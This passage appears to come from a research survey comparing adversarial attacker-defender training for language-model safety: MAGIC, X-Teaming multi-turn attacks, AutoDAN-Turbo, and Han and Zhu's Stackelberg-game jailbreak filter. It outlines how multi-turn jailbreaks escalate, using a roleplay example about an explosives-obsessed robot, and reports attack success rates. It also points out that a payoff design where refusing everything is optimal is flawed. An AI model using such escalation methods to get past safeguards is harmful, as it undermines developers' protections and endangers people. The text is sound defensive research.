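Wen and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The attacker improved early on, the defender caught up, and the results then levelled off, which they describe as an equilibrium. But an automated attack called AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded against their finished defender 55 per cent of the time, as judged by GPT-4o, so the levelling off shows only that the attacker used in training had stopped improving.

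### Turn order in a conversation

All three systems train on rounds that end after one reply. Real attackers can continue the conversation, and MAGIC's weakest result is against X-Teaming, in which language models plan an attack over several turns. An X-Teaming attack on a seed counts as successful if any of ten strategies works. MAGIC lowered this success rate only from 94.9 to 85.4 per cent. The share of individual attempts that succeeded fell from 50.7 to 43.0 per cent. If the ten attempts were independent, that share would have to fall to about 1 per cent to bring the overall rate down to 10 per cent.

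One remedy is to train the attacker on conversations too. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the attacker first learns to write single prompts against a frozen defender, and then to escalate over several turns and respond to the defender's replies. The method alternates between updating the attacker and updating the defender. On harmful objectives, the defender's reward is 1 minus the attacker's success, so this part of the game is zero-sum up to a constant.

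Planning over several turns matters for the defender because a reply that is safe in itself can help the attacker later. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, give the example of a user who asks the model to play a robot obsessed with explosions. The model declines but offers a safety tip, and the user then asks how the robot would explain smoke. The friendlier reply gave the user a way to continue the exchange, which an outright refusal would have ended.

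Han and Zhu make the defender the leader in each round. The defender replies, and the attacker sees the reply before it writes the next prompt. After a conversation $h$, the defender chooses

$$a_D^*\in\arg\max_{a_D}\;v_D\big(h,\,a_D,\,BR_A(h,a_D)\big),$$

where $BR_A$ is the attacker's best follow-up and $v_D$ is what the rest of the conversation is worth to the defender if both play well. They work out these values by backward induction from the last turn.

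MAGIC makes the attacker the first mover, but this doesn't contradict Han and Zhu. Messages in a chat alternate, so who leads depends on whether a round begins with a prompt or a reply. Backward induction gives the same answer either way if the messages and payoffs are the same. Whether the defender's payoff covers the whole conversation or only the current reply matters more. When the defender is deployed, it leads in either model if its developer leaves it unchanged, because attackers can study a fixed system before they attack.

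Han and Zhu's payoffs are too simple to make the planning problem interesting. A jailbreak is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and every other outcome is worth 0 to both. A blocked conversation is therefore as good for the defender as a helpful one, so rejecting every message is an optimal strategy. The three training games prevent this by including harmless seeds.

Computing the full equilibrium is intractable, so Han and Zhu look for a local one. If the current prompt has not caused a jailbreak, they require the average success of similar prompts to be below a small number $\varepsilon$. This is weaker than an equilibrium, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and the average can be low even when such a prompt exists. If one similar prompt in a hundred succeeds, for example, the average is only 0.01.

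Their defence is a filter in front of an unchanged model. After each safe exchange, the filter simulates prompts that an attacker might send next and stores those that would cause a jailbreak. It blocks any new prompt very close in meaning to a stored prompt or to an earlier successful attack. They tested it with DeepSeek-V3 against an attacker that searched for jailbreaks for 200 rounds and favoured the most promising directions. The average number of jailbreaks fell from 79.0 to 39.4. With 100 rounds, it fell from 46.4 to 17.7 for DeepSeek-V3, but only from 33.8 to 27.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

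The filter had an advantage in these tests because it simulated attacks with the same basic search method that the attacker used. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocked prompts that the filter would hardly affect ordinary use, but they report no tests with harmless requests.
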